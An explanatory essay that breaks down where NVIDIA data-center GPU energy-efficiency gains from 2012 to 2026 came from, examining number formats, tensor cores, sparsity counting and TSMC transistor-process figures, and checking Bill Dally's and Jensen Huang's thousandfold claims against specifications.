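# Where AI chip energy-efficiency gains came from: transistors, architecture and number formats

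## Energy per operation and how a gain is divided into factors

The energy efficiency of an AI chip is the amount of arithmetic it does per unit of electricity. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, mostly multiply large tables of numbers called matrices. Much of that work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for drawing images that NVIDIA and others adapted for data centers. A data center has a limited power supply, so chips that do twice the arithmetic per watt roughly double what it can compute.

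Between 2012 and 2022, the energy that an NVIDIA data-center GPU spends on one arithmetic operation fell more than a hundredfold. Transistors got smaller, chips gained units dedicated to matrix multiplication, and the numbers inside the networks shrank from 32 bits to 8. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally put the gain in speed at a thousandfold in ten years. Dividing the gain among these causes is harder than it looks, partly because the units are easy to use loosely.

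### Counting operations

In a chip specification, an operation is one addition or one multiplication. Matrix multiplication uses them in pairs, multiplying two numbers and then adding the product to a running total. Engineers call the pair a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and specifications count it as two operations. An experimental NVIDIA chip does 1,024 MACs per clock cycle at up to 1,760 MHz, or 1.8 trillion MACs per second, which the company lists as 3.6 trillion operations per second.

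Every operation also has a number format, which sets how many bits represent each number and what those bits are used for. FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format, has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the number's scale) and 23 for the fraction (its digits). FP16 has 16 bits. FP8 and INT8 have 8, and INT8 represents only whole numbers. Multiplying two FP8 numbers takes far less work than multiplying two FP32 numbers, but each counts as one operation in a chip's specification, which causes much of the disagreement about efficiency gains.

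The specification sheet also gives peak throughput and thermal design power (TDP). Peak throughput is the most operations per second the chip can perform, a rate that real programs seldom reach. TDP is the power its maker rates the chip to draw. Neither is a measurement of a chip at work. Dividing TDP by peak throughput gives the energy per operation. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that performs a trillion operations per second on one watt performs 10¹² operations per joule, and each operation uses 10⁻¹² joules, or one picojoule (pJ). So 1 TOPS/W (a trillion operations per second per watt) corresponds to 1 pJ per operation, and 2 TOPS/W to 0.5 pJ, because each measure is the inverse of the other.

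NVIDIA launched the K20X in 2012. Its board specification, *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (NVIDIA, 2013), lists 2,688 processor cores at 732 MHz and a board power of 235 W. Each core can finish one FP32 multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two operations, so the peak is 2,688 × 732 million × 2, or 3.94 trillion operations per second. This is slightly below the 3.95 trillion in NVIDIA's sales datasheet (2013). Dividing 235 W by 3.94 trillion operations per second gives about 60 pJ per operation.

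For the H100, its 2022 counterpart, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion FP8 operations per second at up to 700 W. That number assumes structured sparsity, in which two of every four weights (the network's stored numbers) are zero. The chip skips the operations on those zeros, but NVIDIA still counts them. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet. At 700 W, this dense rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second gives about 0.35 pJ per operation.

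| Chip and operation | Trillion operations per second | Rated power (W) | Energy per operation (pJ) | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, FP32 | 3.94 | 235 | 60 | 0.017 |
| H100, FP32 | 67 | 700 | 10.4 | 0.096 |
| H100, FP16, dense | 990 | 700 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| H100, FP8, dense | 1,979 | 700 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| H100, FP8, with sparsity | 3,958 | 700 | 0.18 | 5.7 |

Energy per operation fell about 169-fold from the K20X's FP32 to the H100's dense FP8. Throughput rose more, 503-fold, because the H100 draws three times the power. Counting skipped zeros as operations raises these figures to 338-fold and a little over a thousandfold. Comparing FP32 with FP32 gives an energy reduction of less than sixfold. That comparison is unfavorable to the H100, since it attributes the chip's whole 700 W to FP32 units that occupy only part of it, but the calculation is as valid as the others.

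Dividing peak throughput by TDP is crude but normal practice. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, use it to compare five generations of Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and report a gain of about 29-fold from 2017 to 2025. The older chip's figure is for BF16, a 16-bit format, and the newer one's is for FP8. With BF16 for both, the gain would be about 15-fold. Some published figures cannot be reconstructed. One of Dally's slides lists the H100 at 9 TOPS/W, but 700 W and the throughput on the same slide give 2.9, or 5.7 with sparsity. The 9 may assume a power draw well below the rating.

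*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour at full load doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now called Koomey's law. Koomey re-examined the years after 2000 in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years. He attributed the slowdown to the end of the era in which shrinking a transistor also cut its power in proportion.

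The best supercomputers have improved at roughly the slower pace, a doubling every 2.6 years, which comes to about 14-fold in a decade. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that they went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. The dense FP8 gain of 169-fold is about twelve times the 14-fold gain, so ordinary progress in general-purpose computing doesn't explain most of it.

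### What the picojoules pay for

A chip spends energy on instruction overhead and data movement as well as arithmetic. Instruction overhead is the energy used to fetch an instruction, decode it, and read its operands from registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units. Data movement brings numbers from larger, more distant memories and puts results back. The boundary between the two is a matter of convention, since reading a register also moves data. A sensible rule is to count register reads as overhead, because they come with every instruction, and access to anything farther away as movement.

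Dally estimates that one instruction on a general-purpose processor of the kind in older phones uses about 250 pJ. If the instruction is a 16-bit addition, the addition itself uses only 0.032 pJ, and the other 99.99 percent of the energy is overhead. GPUs use less energy, around 30 pJ per instruction.

For the other two parts, chip designers use a table that Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, presented at a circuits conference in 2014 in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. By then, the field could no longer count on more energy-efficient transistors to limit power use. The table's values are for 45 nm, a process node (a generation of transistor manufacturing) that was already a few years old. Node names are written as lengths, but they no longer measure any part of the transistor.

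| Step, at 45 nm | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 16-bit integer addition | 0.05 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from an 8 KB on-chip memory (SRAM) | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from main memory (DRAM) | 640 |

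An FP32 multiplication uses more than 18 times as much energy as an 8-bit one. A read from even a small on-chip memory uses more than either, and a read from main memory, which sits on separate chips, uses as much as 173 FP32 multiplications or 3,200 8-bit ones. If a designer reduces the energy of multiplications but not of reads, reads will soon account for almost all the energy used.

This is because a chip uses energy mainly to charge and discharge its wires and transistors. Each charge takes ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which grows with the length of the wire. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) gives more recent round numbers: about 1 femtojoule (a thousandth of a picojoule) per bit for an addition, 50 per bit for reading a small memory, and 100 per bit for every millimeter a number travels across the chip. By these figures, an addition uses as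 much energy as moving its operand a hundredth of a millimeter. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, instead divide the same energy into transistor switching, the charging of wires, and leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they do nothing. That division suits questions about physical limits, but the split into arithmetic, overhead and movement is more useful for asking what a designer changed.

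Horowitz's numbers are old but still used. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) cites them to explain why Google built the TPU. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares them with figures that Google's engineers published for 7 nm. At 7 nm, an FP32 multiplication takes 1.31 pJ instead of 3.7, and a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.03 pJ instead of 0.1. Reading 64 bits from conventional main memory still takes about 1,300 pJ, though the stacked memory in AI accelerators needs only 250 to 450. Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory maker with an interest in making data movement look like the main problem, but the figures support the paper on this point. Horowitz's arithmetic values are therefore about three times too high for a current chip, while his ratio of memory energy to arithmetic energy is, if anything, too low for conventional memory.

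Horowitz's table allows a rough estimate of how much of the K20X's 60 pJ per operation goes to arithmetic. An FP32 multiply-add takes 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 pJ at 45 nm, or 2.3 pJ for each of its two operations, which is about 4 percent of the 60 pJ. The K20X was made on a newer 28 nm process, which should make the true figure lower. A fast GPU multiplier may well use more energy than Horowitz's, but it would have to use ten times as much for arithmetic to become a large share of the total.

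Instruction overhead uses more energy than the arithmetic. At Dally's 30 pJ per instruction and one instruction per multiply-add, which counts as two operations, it comes to 15 pJ per operation. Main memory also uses more than the arithmetic, at about 10 pJ per operation. Each 32-bit read takes 640 pJ, but the board's bandwidth of 250 gigabytes per second allows only one read for every 63 operations at the chip's peak rate.

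That leaves more than 30 pJ for on-chip memories, long wires, clock signals, leakage, power-supply losses and any gap between the rated and actual power draw. The specification does not include a breakdown. One clue is the board's idle draw of 25 W, which at peak throughput would be 6 pJ per operation, nearly three times the energy used for arithmetic.

Every step of this estimate is rough, but its main conclusion holds. Nearly all of the 60 pJ saved per operation had been going to something other than arithmetic. If the K20X's multipliers and adders had used no energy, the chip would have saved only a few percent. By this estimate, an H100 operation uses about a sixth as much energy in total as the K20X used for arithmetic alone, and better multipliers could not have achieved that by themselves.

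### Shares of a gain that multiplies

Efficiency gains multiply, so a total gain is divided into factors whose product equals it. Suppose a chip uses 100 pJ per operation, 80 for overhead and 20 for arithmetic. Its designers add a tensor core, a unit that performs many MACs under a single instruction, and overhead falls to 5 pJ. The operation now uses 25 pJ, a fourfold gain. They then move to a shorter number format, which cuts arithmetic from 20 pJ to 5 and energy per operation to 10 pJ, a further 2.5-fold gain. The total gain is 4 × 2.5 = 10.

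Logarithms turn the product into a sum. A factor's log share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain, and it is the same in any base. In base 10, the logarithm of 4 is 0.60, that of 2.5 is 0.40, and that of 10 is 1, so the tensor core accounts for 60 percent of the gain and the number format for 40 percent. For the real chips above, the 503-fold rise in throughput is the product of a 169-fold gain in efficiency and a threefold rise in power, and the extra power has a log share of a little over a sixth.

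The number of picojoules an improvement saves depends on when it is introduced. On the hypothetical chip, a better transistor that halves the energy of every operation saves 50 pJ if it is introduced first and 5 pJ if it is introduced last. On a logarithmic scale, it counts the same in both cases.

Even with logarithms, each change's share of the gain depends on the order in which the changes are counted. If the invented chip gets its shorter number format first, arithmetic falls from 20 pJ to 5 pJ and the whole operation from 100 pJ to 85 pJ, a 1.18-fold gain. The tensor core then cuts the operation from 85 pJ to 10 pJ, an 8.5-fold gain. The two changes and the total gain are the same as before, but the number format's share has fallen from 40 percent to 7 percent.

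This happens because the two changes reduce different parts of the energy per operation, and a multiplication that uses less energy barely lowers the total while overhead is much larger. In the K20X, arithmetic took roughly 4 percent of the energy, an even smaller share than in the invented chip. A percentage credited to number formats therefore means little unless the reader knows which factor the analyst separated out first.

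## NVIDIA's thousandfold claim and its four factors

In August 2023, at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers, NVIDIA's Bill Dally split a thousandfold improvement among number formats, new instructions, smaller transistors and sparsity. He called the improvement Huang's law, a five-year-old label that people had already used for at least three different rates of progress.

### Three rates under one name

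Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, announced "a new law" at the company's GPU conference in 2018. His example was molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms and molecules move, rather than AI. According to *There's a new law going on*, a history of this "law" in the newsletter The Chip Letter, he said NVIDIA's chips had made these simulations 25 times faster in five years, compared with a tenfold gain from Moore's law.

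The comparison used a generous estimate of Moore's law. Under the usual form of the law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which gives a less than sixfold increase in five years. Huang's tenfold figure matches a looser version in which performance doubles every 18 months.

Tekla Perry, who covered the speech for *IEEE Spectrum*, supplied the name "Huang's Law". In *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*, Perry reports that Huang wanted to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory technology and algorithms as well as in circuits.

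Christopher Mims applied the label to AI in a 2020 Wall Street Journal column, writing that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". He cited evidence of much faster growth from Dally, who told him that NVIDIA's chips had become 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020.

The 317-fold figure comes from dividing the 1,248 trillion operations per second that Dally plots for the A100, NVIDIA's top chip in May 2020, by the K20X's 3.94 trillion. But the 1,248 includes operations that the A100 skips under structured sparsity. Without them, the gain is 158-fold, and the average yearly rate falls from 2.15-fold to 1.96-fold. Mims's remark that performance had more than doubled every year was therefore true only if the skipped operations are counted.

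NVIDIA adopted a faster rate than Mims's. Merritt's post on the company's blog, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, described Huang's law as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year. Over ten years, performance would grow 32-fold if it doubled every two years, 625-fold at Huang's original rate, and 1,024-fold if it doubled every year. Only the yearly doubling fits the thousandfold gain that Dally presented in 2023.

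Joel Hruska of the website ExtremeTech disputed Huang's law in 2020. He argued that it could not exist independently of Moore's law, that eight years were too few to establish a trend, and that chipmakers had been making the easiest improvements, which would run out. He suggested waiting until 2030 to judge. The Chip Letter considers the first objection only partly right, because most of the gain came from sources other than Moore's law, but agrees with the last. It proposes a weaker law, under which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate.

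### Seven chips and four factors

Dally's Hot Chips chart, titled "Single-Chip Inference Performance - 1000X in 10 years", has seven points, from the K20X to the H100. Inference means running a trained network, but the points show peak rates, not the speed of any particular network. The axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS", but the figures for the four oldest chips are for FP32 or FP16 because those chips had no fast 8-bit units.

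| Chip | Year | Process (nm) | Format behind the figure | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the chip before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 | FP32 | 3.94 | |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 | FP32 | 6.84 | 1.7 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 | FP16 | 21.2 | 3.1 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 5.9 |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 16 | INT8, tensor cores | 261 | 2.1 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 | INT8, with sparsity | 1,248 | 4.8 |
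| H100 | 2022 | 5 | FP8, with sparsity | 4,000 | 3.2 |

The gains at each step multiply to 1,015. The largest, from the P100 to the V100, came with the first tensor cores and kept the same number format and process node. By Dally's account the Q8000 was also a 16 nm chip, so throughput rose twelvefold between 2016 and 2018 without a new generation of transistors.

Dally listed four factors next to the chart. He credited number representation, the move from FP32 through FP16 to 8 bits, with a gain of about 16; complex instructions, which do many multiply-accumulates at once and include the tensor cores, with 12.5; process, from 28 nm to 5 nm, with 2.5; and sparsity with 2. The product 16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 is exactly 1,000. On a log scale, number representation accounts for 40 percent of the gain, complex instructions 37 percent, process 13 percent and sparsity 10 percent.

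Because the four factors multiply, dividing each one by 1,000 doesn't give its share of the thousandfold gain; that takes logarithms. The Chip Letter puts the contribution of process at "only 1/40" of the gain, a slip for 1/400. The corrected fraction is also misleading, because the same method gives number representation 16 parts in 1,000 and all four factors together about 3 percent of the gain. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on NVIDIA's blog, has a milder version of the problem. It reports that the move from 28 nm to 5 nm "only accounted for 2.5x of the total gains", which is correct but sounds much smaller than process's logarithmic share of about an eighth.

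The 12.5 is somewhat suspect. It is the only factor with an unusual value, and it is exactly what remains after dividing 1,000 by the other three. Dally may have measured it, but his slides contain no derivation, and it looks like a remainder. If so, it also includes whatever the other three factors leave out, such as larger chips, higher clock rates and more power.

The factor of 16 comes from a calculation about energy. Dally explained in the keynote that the energy of a multiplication is proportional to the square of the number of bits, according to StatNano (2023), which republished IEEE Spectrum's report of the talk. Halving the bits therefore cuts the energy by a factor of four, and going from 32 bits to 8 halves them twice, which cuts it by a factor of 16.

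The chart, however, plots throughput, and halving the number of bits has only doubled throughput, as the H100's dense FP16 and FP8 rates show. By that measure, the move from 32 bits to 8 contributes a factor of 4 instead of 16, and its log share drops from 40 percent to 20. The total is still a thousand, so something else on the chip must account for the missing factor of four.

### From throughput to energy

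The H100 draws three times as much power as the K20X, so the chart's thousandfold gain is only about 340-fold per watt, or 170-fold excluding the gain from skipping zeros.

The four factors leave out power, although its threefold rise accounts for 16 percent of the chart's gain on a log scale, more than process or sparsity. If all four measured only efficiency, the extra power would multiply their combined gain, and the H100 would be about 3,000 times as fast as the K20X. It is a thousand times as fast, so some of the factors must include the effect of the extra power.

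The process entry is probably not one of them. Dally explained how he arrived at it in his May 2026 lecture in Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). By then the entry was 3, for the move from 28 nm to 4 nm, and he said he had based it on performance per watt. Going by the node names, one would expect a gain of seven, he said, but the numbers in those names are "a little bit made up". The metal pitch, the spacing of the wires on the chip, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. The 2023 entry of 2.5 is for a slightly older node and presumably rests on the same measure.

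Smaller transistors save energy and also let a designer fit more arithmetic units on the same piece of silicon. When performance per watt is the measure, the energy saving counts toward process, while any throughput from the additional units counts toward another factor, most likely complex instructions. Hruska's complaint that Huang's law depends on Moore's law is stronger than process's 13 percent share suggests, because a tensor core uses transistors that an older process could not have supplied in the same numbers.

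The four factors measure different things. The process factor is a gain in performance per watt, the number-format factor describes the energy of one multiplication, and the sparsity factor is a rule for counting operations in a specification. Dally multiplied them with the complex-instruction factor to get a thousandfold gain in throughput. The complex-instruction factor may have been chosen to bring the product to exactly a thousand, so that total doesn't confirm the individual factors.

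### The list in 2024 and 2026

Dally extended the chart in November 2024 for a workshop at the US National Academies on the electricity use of AI data centers. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he added the B200, NVIDIA's next chip after the H100, at 20,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, a 5,000-fold gain over the K20X in 12 years. He also gave a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency.

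| Factor | 2023 list | Log share | 2024 list | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Die size | | | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

The new entry is die size. A die is one continuous piece of silicon, and manufacturing equipment limits its size. The B200 consists of two dies of the maximum size, which NVIDIA joined and sells as one GPU.

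A second die doubles throughput but also needs its own power, so it should not improve operations per watt. The product of the other entries is 2,400, nearly twice the stated efficiency gain of 1,250, so they are not a breakdown of that gain.

Power explains the difference here too. Gains of 5,000 times in throughput and 1,250 times in efficiency imply that the B200 draws four times the K20X's power, or about 940 W. The B200 has two dies, so each draws twice the K20X's power. Dividing 2,400 by 2 gives 1,200, close to Dally's 1,250. The same correction reduces the thousandfold gain claimed in 2023 to about 340, since the H100's single die draws three times the K20X's power. Each list overstates the efficiency gain by roughly the rise in power per die.

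Dally nevertheless uses the entries to explain efficiency. His closing slide in 2024 lists number representation, sparsity and complex instructions under the heading of a 1,250-fold improvement in hardware efficiency. All three are surely among the causes, but the sizes he assigns them elsewhere in the talk belong to a different total, so they don't show how much energy each one saved. The 1,250 also counts skipped zeros, because the 20,000 figure does. Using dense figures, the improvement is about 625-fold.

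Much of the recent progress, from the H100 to the B200, came from a shorter number format and a second die. The chart rises fivefold between the two chips, from 4,000 to 20,000. In FP8, the H100's format, the B200 reaches 10,000, or 5,000 for each of its two dies, which is only 1.25 times the figure for the H100's single die. The shorter format and the extra die account for 86 percent of the step on a log scale.

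Energy efficiency improved more than speed in this comparison. At the 940 W that Dally's figures imply, the B200 delivers 10.6 TOPS/W in FP8 with sparsity, almost 1.9 times the H100's 5.7. Each B200 die draws about 470 W, compared with 700 W for the H100's. NVIDIA took much of the improvement as lower power per die, which a throughput chart doesn't show.

Huang had made another version of the claim a few months earlier, at the COMPUTEX trade show in Taiwan in June 2024. IoT World Today reports that he claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's 2016 chips to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The older figure is for FP16 and the newer one is for FP4 with sparsity. Converting the newer figure to dense FP16 means dividing it by two for sparsity and by about four for the format, which leaves 2,500 trillion operations per second and a gain of about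 130. Huang also claimed a 350-fold reduction in the energy needed to run the language model GPT-4, but that figure is for a whole model's output, not single operations.

The claim is more impressive than Dally's because it covers a shorter period. Its 2016 starting point helps, since it leaves out the four years from the K20X to the P100, which brought only a fivefold gain, and still includes the arrival of tensor cores in 2017.

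Dally went through the 5,000-fold version again in Singapore. He said NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit" with the two dies, and in answer to a question he called the gain "really 2,500". He also described the number formats differently from his own list. He said that going from FP32 to FP16 gained a factor of four, going to 8 bits another four, and going to 4 bits "almost 4x" more. These gains multiply to nearly 64, but his total was 32. That total works only if the last halving counts as two, its gain in throughput, while the earlier halvings count as four each, their saving in the energy of a multiplication.

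Huang now claims a millionfold speedup in a decade, according to The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*. That figure is for computing as a whole, not for one chip's arithmetic.

### The objection to mixing formats

Every version of the claim compares earlier chips using longer number formats with later chips using shorter ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, MIT, 2026) says it is questionable to describe past progress by putting operations of different precision on one trend line, because shorter formats can do less. It says using that trend to forecast is plainly incorrect, because formats can't keep shrinking.

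The COMPUTEX version of the claim implies growth of 138 percent a year, a doubling every 0.8 years. The trend across 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs is 62 percent a year for dense FP16 operations and 73 percent with sparsity. Over ten years, growth of 138 percent a year would make a chip about 5,800 times as fast, compared with about 130 times at 62 percent.

Measured by the B200's dense FP16 rate, the gain over the same eight years is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year. Using one format and leaving out sparsity therefore removes 54 of the 76 percentage points between the COMPUTEX rate and the study's dense trend. The remaining 22 points have to do with the choice of chips and years. Huang compared two flagships, one from just before tensor cores were introduced and one from the end of the period, while Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a curve to flagships and lesser chips from 2007 on. When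 they used only the fastest GPU of each year, the dense rate was 69 percent a year.

The criticism needs two qualifications. First, the 138 percent figure comes from the COMPUTEX version. Dally's own charts imply slower growth, doubling about every year, for both the 1,000-fold gain in ten years and the 5,000-fold gain in twelve. Second, the study's FP16 trend also mixes formats somewhat. NVIDIA's chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the FP32 rate for earlier chips. Their justification, that those chips had to emulate FP16 with FP32 units, is reasonable, but it means the trend includes one halving of the format. Their trend for 32-bit operations throughout is 51 percent a year.

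Whether mixing number formats misrepresents past gains depends on what the buyer uses the chip for. Someone who runs a trained language model and gets equally good answers in FP8 and FP32 has gained from the shorter format, and a trend confined to FP16 omits part of that gain. Climate simulations that need 64-bit numbers have gained nothing from shorter formats. Dally's chart covers inference, where the case for counting shorter formats is strongest. Even there, an FP4 operation doesn't fully replace an FP32 one. Dally described NVIDIA's 4-bit format as comparable in accuracy to an ordinary format of about six bits. The format also uses an additional half bit per number for scale factors.

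The objection is harder to answer as a forecast. NVIDIA's chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more lead to a single bit. At the Singapore lecture, an audience member told Dally that number formats seemed unlikely to deliver gains on the past scale again. Dally agreed that the easy things were gone and that what comes after FP4 would be harder than the step from FP32 to FP16, but he still saw "room for a bunch of doublings". He also expected little help from transistors, and NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes him on "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself".

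He rejected the idea that one bit is the lower limit. Arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives common values shorter codes, can store a number in less than one bit on average. That would reduce the energy used to store and move numbers, but it would reduce the energy used for arithmetic less, because the chip has to decode each number before multiplying it.

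## What smaller transistors contributed

Dally's process factor of 2.5 counts only the energy that smaller transistors save, and it looks low even for that. TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, advertises power savings that multiply to more than tenfold over the same generations. Both numbers are defensible, and most of the difference comes from how designers use better transistors.

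### The energy of a switch

A circuit represents a 1 by charging a stretch of wire and the transistors attached to it, and a 0 by draining them. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws CV² of energy from the power supply. Half of that turns into heat during charging, and the other half when the charge drains away. Halving the capacitance halves the energy, while halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter.

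Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of a wire at about 2 picofarads per centimeter and found that it stayed at that value in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. At the roughly 0.7 volts that current chips use, a full cycle on a millimeter of wire takes 0.2 picofarads × (0.7 volts)², or about 100 femtojoules, which matches Dally's figure per bit.

For decades, each new generation of transistors lowered both C and V. In Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, who worked out its effects, every dimension and the voltage shrink in the same proportion. In a typical shrink, lengths fall to 0.7 of their old value, so a transistor takes up half the area. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, V² to 0.49, and the energy per switch to 0.34. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, each can switch 1.4 times as often, and the power per square millimeter stays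 the same.

The table compares it with two less favorable cases. In both, lengths still fall to 0.7 times their previous value, but the voltage falls by only 10 percent in one and stays the same in the other.

| Voltage after one shrink | Energy per switch | Gain from one shrink | Gain from four shrinks | Power per area at the same clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 of the old value (Dennard) | 0.34 | 2.9 | 72 | 0.7 |
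| 0.9 of the old value | 0.57 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 1.16 |
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.43 |

Going from 28 nm to 5 nm takes about four shrinks. Counting by process names gives five, but TSMC's 16 nm process uses the same wiring as its 20 nm one, according to StatNano's *16FF+ (FinFET Plus)* (2016), a copy of the company's description. The difference between 72 and 4.2 comes from the voltage staying constant. In the last two rows, the chip also produces more heat per square millimeter with each generation, even at the same clock speed.

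Dennard scaling ended around 2003 or 2004. *Field-Effect Transistors based on 2-D Materials* (2023) dates the end to the 130 nm node, when voltage could no longer fall as fast as dimensions. The obstacle is leakage. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but below the threshold it never turns off completely. At room temperature, the leakage current falls at most tenfold for each 60 millivolts below the threshold, a limit set by the physics of heat that doesn't change as transistors shrink. If the supply voltage is lowered, the threshold has to be lowered too, or the transistor becomes slow, and each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold can multiply the leakage by ten.

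Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage tolerable and 0.3 to drive enough current. Lee and Bruck note that Horowitz's 45 nm figures assume 0.9 volts. Six generations of Dennard scaling would have lowered that to about 0.1 volts by 5 nm. The voltage fell only to about 0.7, an average drop of 4 percent per generation, so the actual history lies between the last two rows of the table.

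This gives a way to check Dally's process factor. By his account, wire spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. If capacitance shrank in proportion and voltage stayed constant, energy per switch fell by the same factor, which matches his figure. If voltage also fell from 0.9 to 0.7 volts over the same period, the squared voltage term contributes another factor of 1.65, for a total close to 5.

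### TSMC's figures for each node

The two main figures TSMC publishes for a new process are how much less power a circuit draws at the same speed and how much faster it runs at the same power. A designer can take one gain or part of each, but not both in full.

The step from 28 nm to 16 nm, which NVIDIA took with the P100 in 2016, was the largest. TSMC describes 16 nm as using 70 percent less power or running more than 65 percent faster than 28 nm, at about twice the density. The same description puts the power saving over 20 nm, a node NVIDIA skipped, at 60 percent, but a TSMC press release (2014) put it at 50 percent. With the lower figure, the saving from 28 nm would be about 62 percent instead of 70.

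Much of that step came from changing the transistor's shape. At 16 nm, TSMC replaced flat transistors with FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a thin upright fin and controls the current from three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older-style transistors, the number on an H100, would leak 520 W in total, while FinFETs with very low leakage would leak about 0.01 W. A real GPU surely leaks far more than 0.01 W, since fast transistors leak more than low-power ones, but with the older kind, leakage alone could have used most of the H100's 700 W.

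The V100, from 2017, was a 12 nm chip, but TSMC's annual report for that year described 12 nm as the latest member of the 16 nm family. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, called 12 nm an optical shrink, meaning essentially the same design printed smaller. TSMC's figures for 7 nm use 16 nm as the baseline, so the multiplication doesn't include a separate factor for 12 nm.

TSMC's stated power saving for the move from 16 nm to 7 nm, the A100's node, has changed from 65 percent in its 2018 annual report to 55 percent on its current web page. Cadence reported 58 percent. Later steps are smaller. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports TSMC's rule of thumb that each major node cuts power by about 30 percent or raises speed by 15 to 18 percent. This covers the move to the 5 nm family, which includes the H100's process and the "4 nm" refinements.

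NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3 nm process. TSMC promises "over 30%" less power than 5 nm for N3E, the mainstream version of 3 nm. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gives the reduction as 32 percent, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* gives it as 34 percent, with another 5 to 10 percent from the refinement that followed.

| Step | Less power at the same speed | Gain in efficiency | Or more speed at the same power |
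|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 16 nm | 70% | 3.3 | 65% |
| 16 to 7 nm | 55% | 2.2 | 30% |
| 7 to 5 nm | 30% | 1.4 | 15–18% |
| 28 to 5 nm, multiplied | 91% | 10.6 | 150% |
| 5 to 3 nm | 34% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 28 to 3 nm, multiplied | 94% | 16 | 195% |

TSMC's published power figures imply a gain of 8.5 to 13.6 times from 28 nm to 5 nm, depending on which figures are used. Even the lowest estimate is more than three times Dally's 2.5.

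The factors in the last column, however, multiply to 2.5 (1.65 × 1.3 × 1.165). A chip that runs 2.5 times as fast on the same power also has 2.5 times the performance per watt. Dally's factor and TSMC's tenfold are therefore both gains in performance per watt from the same transistors, and the difference is how fast the designer runs them.

NVIDIA ran the smaller transistors fast. The K20X's cores worked at 732 MHz, and the H100's figures assume 1.83 GHz, 2.5 times as fast. The exact agreement is partly luck, because clock speed also depends on how finely designers divide the work into steps, and Dally never said he had multiplied foundry speeds. But it makes his number easy to believe as a description of what NVIDIA did.

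NVIDIA probably could not have achieved the full tenfold gain by keeping the clock at its 2012 speed. On a given transistor, the energy per switch varies with V², so the roughly fourfold difference between 10.6 and 2.5 corresponds to a twofold difference in voltage. A chip that now runs at 0.7 volts would have to run at 0.35, well under the practical minimum that Ho and colleagues cite. Each of TSMC's figures describes one step from one node to the next, and multiplying three of them assumes that designers can keep getting the same savings from lower voltage even as it approaches that minimum.

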